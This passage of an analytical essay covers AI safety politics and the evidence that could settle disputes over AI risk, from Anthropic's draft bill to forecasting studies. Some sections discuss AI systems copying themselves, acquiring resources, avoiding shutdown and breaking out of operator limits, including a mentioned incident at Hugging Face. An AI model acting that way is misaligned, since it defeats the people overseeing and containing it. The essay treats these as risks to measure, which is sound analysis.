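| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Wrote it | Many safety advocates condemned it |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. Amodei says he spent hours a day on it for several weeks, and that one investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill. He also read economic theory to see whether the charge of regulatory capture had merit, and concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made little sense. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the other companies' behaviour supports him. Firms that expect a rule to drive out their rivals don't usually fight it, and these firms fought until the governor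 vetoed the bill. The Illinois law is better evidence for Coulter's argument, because two of the largest companies wanted it.

The draft federal bill allows a rare comparison between what Anthropic asked for in private and what it said in public. In June Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that presented an unacceptable risk. Hashim reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53.

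Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei later admitted that the text overrode too much state law and looked too much like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it, because it was only an attempt to put Anthropic's June proposals into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, had already rejected a similar defence, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants.

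Amodei still defends involving a court. He says that agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax, while those that must justify their decisions work more carefully. This is plausible for routine decisions, but a hearing could take too long if a company were about to release a dangerous model. His argument also doesn't explain why the draft required the court to weigh only the harm of blocking.

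The draft served Anthropic's interests, but not in the way Coulter describes. A bill that makes it harder to stop any company's model protects OpenAI as much as Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an administration that had treated the company capriciously. That explanation fits Karpf's version of the charge, in which sincere people propose rules that suit them.

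### The money behind AI safety

Philanthropists linked to effective altruism have paid for much of the research on AI safety. O'Sullivan argues that this money, and the movement's habit of placing people in government and AI laboratories, did more to spread the idea of superintelligence than any agreement among experts. Funding can explain why so many researchers work on a subject, but it doesn't show whether they are right. O'Sullivan's criticism also differs from the charge of serving AI companies, unless the donors own shares in those companies.

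Some people who warn of catastrophe do serve AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to set up the Future of Life Institute and later led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. But his stake did not make the institute loyal to Anthropic, since its leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed a public attack on the company the day before its shares began trading.

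Campaign money links the warnings to a company more directly. Anthropic supports Public First, and Amodei describes such funding as a defence against Leading the Future. Anthropic may also hope to benefit from the rules Public First's candidates would pass. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, so the two companies were not carrying out a common plan to obtain regulation. His donations would make sense if OpenAI's warnings were advertising and it wanted to avoid strict rules, but they could also reflect a disagreement between Brockman and his colleagues.

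### The statement against Anthropic

Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November. Amodei had signed the same organisation's 2023 statement on extinction. The new statement says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

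Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three specific charges:

- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages while warning the public about it.
- In February it dropped its promises to pause by itself if its models became too dangerous.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The broken promise is the clearest evidence for the accusation, although the company's view that pausing alone achieves little would also explain the change. On lobbying, the draft federal bill supports the accusation, but Anthropic's position in Massachusetts counts against it.

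The signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Roman Yampolskiy, who both consider AI extremely dangerous. If they were warning of catastrophe to help AI companies, they would be unlikely to denounce one of the most important ones just before its stock offering. But Steven Pinker also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. They could sign without believing in the danger, because the accusation is one of hypocrisy. People who want no regulation can also agree with the phrase "self-serving regulation", and so can people who found Anthropic's draft too weak.

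Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the press the signatories all see a danger in a company that mistakes its own power for the common good, though they agree on little else. Some signatories have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because the legal shops would be closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers quietly supported them for profit. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the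 heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

The pattern requires both groups to back the same rule, and with AI they often haven't. Safety advocates supported SB 1047 while the large companies fought it. Anthropic wrote the federal draft, and safety advocates condemned it. The Illinois law fits better, since leading companies endorsed the kind of audit that many safety advocates want. The companies also differ from bootleggers, who ignored the Sunday law and kept selling. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to obey an audit law themselves, so they gain only if it burdens their competitors more.

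Even where the pattern fits, it doesn't show that a rule is bad. Public health campaigners also supported the tobacco law that Philip Morris wanted, and the company's support didn't make their reasons worse. A company's influence is more likely to affect details that campaigners who agree with a bill's purpose may overlook, such as who pays the evaluators or whether an agency needs a court's permission to act.

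## What the sides disagree about and what evidence would settle it

To learn how dangerous AI is and which rules would help, a government needs more than knowledge of everyone's motives. People have to find the cruxes of the dispute, meaning the questions whose answers would change somebody's conclusion. One research team has looked for cruxes in recorded interviews, and another has looked for them by having opponents argue with each other for two months.

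### Arguments from 493 podcast episodes

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI's effects in episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026). They used language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

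On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models judged that 82% of these pairs had incompatible conclusions. They then searched each of those pairs for conflicting claims and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another one.

Some kinds of premise are more common than others, so the researchers compared the results with what they would expect by chance. If 30% of the premises in two arguments are about causes, they would expect about 30% of the disagreements to be about causes too.

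| Subject of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how AI works and what it will do. Both sides cite many facts but argue about them less than you might expect, partly because people like to support their arguments with facts that nobody disputes.

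A comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy shows what the method produces. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while rewriting itself. The models found seven disagreements between them, of which three were roots:

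- Will AI become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems defeat rogue ones?
- People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies, but does that record apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. The last question is about whether the past is a good guide to the future. The models labelled it a disagreement about facts, but somebody else might call it a forecast, so the broad pattern in the table deserves more trust than the exact percentages.

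Arguments about jobs contradicted each other much less often, in 37% of pairs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help, and about what society owes the people who lose their jobs if the change is good on average. The second disagreement is about values, so more data wouldn't settle every argument about ordinary harms.

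The study's weakest finding is that values matter little. Speakers left 43% of their value premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise, so the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check how the models later classified the disagreements. The podcast leans towards science and technology, and its guests may talk less about rights than members of a parliament would. The method also can't detect reasons that speakers keep private. The researchers compared opinions about existential risk, not about law. Two guests could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about whether a government should be able to block a model.

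### Two months of argument between opponents

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were mostly AI safety researchers, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

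At the start, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% among the worried participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

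Participants also suggested about 250 possible cruxes that events would settle by 2030. For each of the most promising, they estimated how likely the event was and how they would rate the risk if it happened. The table gives the median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of the event | Worried group: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
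|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
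| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Each group would change its views most if people it already trusted changed theirs. The sceptics would hardly change their views if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, and several said those researchers' opinions did not affect their own.

Answering the question about evaluators would narrow the disagreement most, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of that would come from worried participants lowering their estimates slightly if evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030. If evaluators did find these abilities, one such pair would move further apart, because the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.20% to 0.22% and the worried participant's from 22.9% to 30.5%.

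Some events that look important would hardly have changed either group's estimate of the risk. One was a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people, a threshold set out in the study's published data and code, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*. An attack of that size could meet California's definition of a catastrophe without changing anyone's mind about extinction. Another was AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030, which the participants gave only a 10% to 20% chance.

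### Why their views barely converged

Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for their disagreement. Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't logically expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to a 0.1% risk. A confident sceptic must therefore expect most evidence to change their estimate very little.

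The groups also disagreed more about timing than about what AI could eventually do. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as the death of half of humanity, the worried group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

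These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

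The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their forecasting records don't settle whom to believe either.

Adversarial collaborations often produce little convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. Only about 34% reported a change in beliefs, and another 41% said it was complicated.

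The AI study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the worried participants. The study's definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines. Some people fear that outcome more than extinction, and the study can't show whether the two groups would have disagreed less about it.

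### Observations that should change minds

Koçak and colleagues argue that evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts, and that research can narrow disagreements about causes. This works better if people say beforehand what would change their minds. Lawmakers don't have to wait for agreement about what will happen by 2100, because whether a law is worthwhile depends partly on things researchers could measure within a few years.

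| Question | Would strengthen the case for frontier rules | Would weaken it | Who could measure it, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do failures of control grow as models improve? | Newer models fail more often or more seriously at the same tasks | Failures become rarer and milder over several generations | Evaluators working inside companies, by the end of 2027 |
| Do companies contain serious incidents? | Outsiders notice first, or the operator can't stop the system | Operators notice and stop it quickly | State agencies that receive incident reports, by early 2028 |
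| Does AI speed up its own development? | Companies reach new capabilities several times faster with the same chips | Shortages of chips and slow experiments keep progress steady | Companies, with outside evaluators checking, by 2028 |
| Do safety rules reduce competition? | New companies keep reaching the frontier | Challengers sell out or stay small to avoid the rules | Competition authorities and economists, by 2029 |
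| Does enforcement against ordinary harms fall as catastrophe law grows? | Enforcement holds up in states with frontier laws | It falls there but not in similar states | State auditors and researchers, by 2029 |

The dates depend on companies and agencies starting to collect comparable figures in 2027. Without those figures, people will still be arguing from single incidents in 2030.

### Failures of control and their containment

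The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. Suppose one model breaks out of its limits 10 times per million tasks and does 20 million tasks a year. Its successor breaks out 4 times per million tasks but does 100 million a year. The rate has fallen by more than half, yet the number of failures has doubled from 200 to 400. An optimist could cite the rate and a pessimist the number, so evaluators would need to publish both, along with how much damage the worst failures did.

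In late 2026, the public has neither figure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the best start so far, a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising than testing one model when it goes on sale. Repeating the pilot every six months with the same tasks would show a trend by the end of 2027. The pilot ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so a second round would also show whether the companies had become more careful since.

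A clean test result would rule out only some dangers. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains this kind of uncertainty with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. If somebody checks one of the three uncertain sides and finds it blank, the maximum falls to three in six, but the minimum stays the same. Likewise, finding that a model can't copy itself lowers the highest reasonable estimate of the danger but doesn't show that the model is safe in other ways.

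LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence about containment is directly relevant. It would help to measure how long a system acted before anyone noticed, who noticed, and whether the operator could stop it. Mitchell thinks the operators could have stopped the models in the attack on Hugging Face but weren't watching. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so reports under it could provide a full year of cases by early 2028. But the law's definition of a reportable incident may leave out attacks that injure nobody, so officials would also need voluntary reports.

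A hundred contained incidents wouldn't prove that companies could contain a much more capable system, but they would be informative if, for instance, the typical time to notice a failure rose from two hours to two days as models improved. The sceptics in the 2023 study required much stronger evidence. If AI killed people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%.

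### AI that speeds up its own development

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about how AI will improve. The project expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to improve gradually, as earlier inventions did.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. If researchers spend half their time programming and half waiting for experiments, AI that makes programming three times faster cuts the length of a project by only a third. Even instant programming would only halve it. A better test would give two similar teams the same number of chips, let only one use the newest models, and compare how long each takes to reach a set result. Companies could run such trials now, but an outside evaluator would have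 to check them because the results affect both share prices and regulation.

As of late 2026, outsiders have no controlled comparison for checking Amodei's claim that AI is already making progress drastically faster. The two camps agreed on a nearer-term test in 2025. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If AI becomes reliable at such tasks much sooner, both camps will have underestimated it, but Narayanan and Kapoor will have to revise their views more.

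Evidence of fast progress wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is. The 2023 participants considered a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely. The eight reasoned that people would evidently have kept very powerful AI under control. Evidence of fast progress would still give lawmakers a reason to hurry, since they would have less time to respond to other dangers.

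### Competition and enforcement

Economists could test whether rules protect large companies from competition by studying AI companies near the threshold where the rules begin to apply, which in California is $500 million in annual revenue. They could check whether an unusual number stop growing just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger rival as they approach it. Few companies are near the threshold, so this may take until 2029, and even then a handful of cases could decide the result.

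Counting the companies at the frontier would be easier but less informative. If the number fell from six to four while the cost of training tripled, the higher cost would explain the drop as well as the law would. So far, the evidence is mostly about which bills companies supported, and it is mixed. Favourable results for a disclosure law would also be weak evidence about licences, which cost more and let officials refuse an applicant.

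Enforcement is a better test of crowding out than the number of new laws, because an agency can neglect a law that stays on the books. Suppose officials in a state with a new frontier law took 40 actions against discriminatory or fraudulent AI in the year before it took effect and 36 in the year after, while the number in similar states without such a law fell from 40 to 30. Enforcement fell less in the state with the frontier law, so its drop from 40 to 36 would not show crowding out. Researchers should also compare staff and budgets, since one large case can take more work than twenty small ones.

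California, New York and Illinois now have frontier laws and most states don't, so the two groups can be compared. But New York's law hasn't taken effect, and a change in one year's figures could reflect a new attorney general or a budget cut. Critics who expect frontier laws to crowd out work on ordinary harms could make their claim testable by saying now how large a fall in the figures they expect. A supporter of frontier laws who saw such a fall would have good reason to demand separate budgets for ordinary harms, though not necessarily to abandon the laws.

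### How much future people count

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all the lives that might have followed.

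Whether future lives count affects which measures a government should choose. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. The first makes a disaster that kills half of humanity one percentage point less likely, and the second makes extinction 0.1 percentage points less likely. With eight billion people alive, the first saves 40 million expected lives and the second saves 8 million, so anyone who counts only living people should choose the first. But if survivors of the smaller disaster would rebuild, and 10 trillion people would live in the future unless humanity went extinct, the second also saves about 10 billion expected future lives.

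Measuring AI cannot settle whether failing to create possible future people would be a loss comparable to killing people who already exist. Philosophers who think it isn't can still support strong rules, as Jones's calculation shows, but they would probably put more money into vaccines and backups and less into preventing the most extreme scenarios. Whether possible lives count also affects how much weight ordinary harms get. A wrong that ruins 40,000 families is serious, but it is tiny beside the loss of trillions of possible lives, which is why AlgorithmWatch objects to letting such totals override people's rights.

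### How much risk some people may impose on others

Drivers impose small risks on strangers without asking each one's permission, so safety regulators have to decide how much risk is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that industry should normally expose members of the public to no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Below about one in a million, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

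Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the worried group's final estimate of 20% is about 1 in 350 a year, far above the British limit. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year, which is below the limit but well above one in a million. Under this standard, companies would have to take reasonable precautions even if the sceptics' estimate were right. One sceptic likewise wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

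But the British limits reflect a judgement about values, and regulators designed them for factories and power stations. A risk of killing everyone at once may deserve a stricter limit than separate accidents that pose the same risk to each person. AI could also save many lives, which might justify a looser limit. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe for faster medical research, while a healthy 20-year-old might refuse. Both would face the same danger, as would a farmer who owns no AI shares and never uses a chatbot.

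A vote could settle which policy a country adopts, but not whether a majority is entitled to risk the lives of those who voted against it or of people in other countries. The same question arises with ordinary harms. A fraud detection program might save taxpayers money overall while wrongly accusing one family in a thousand. Better statistics would clarify how much harm those families bear for the benefit of the rest, but would not settle whether it is fair to impose it on them.
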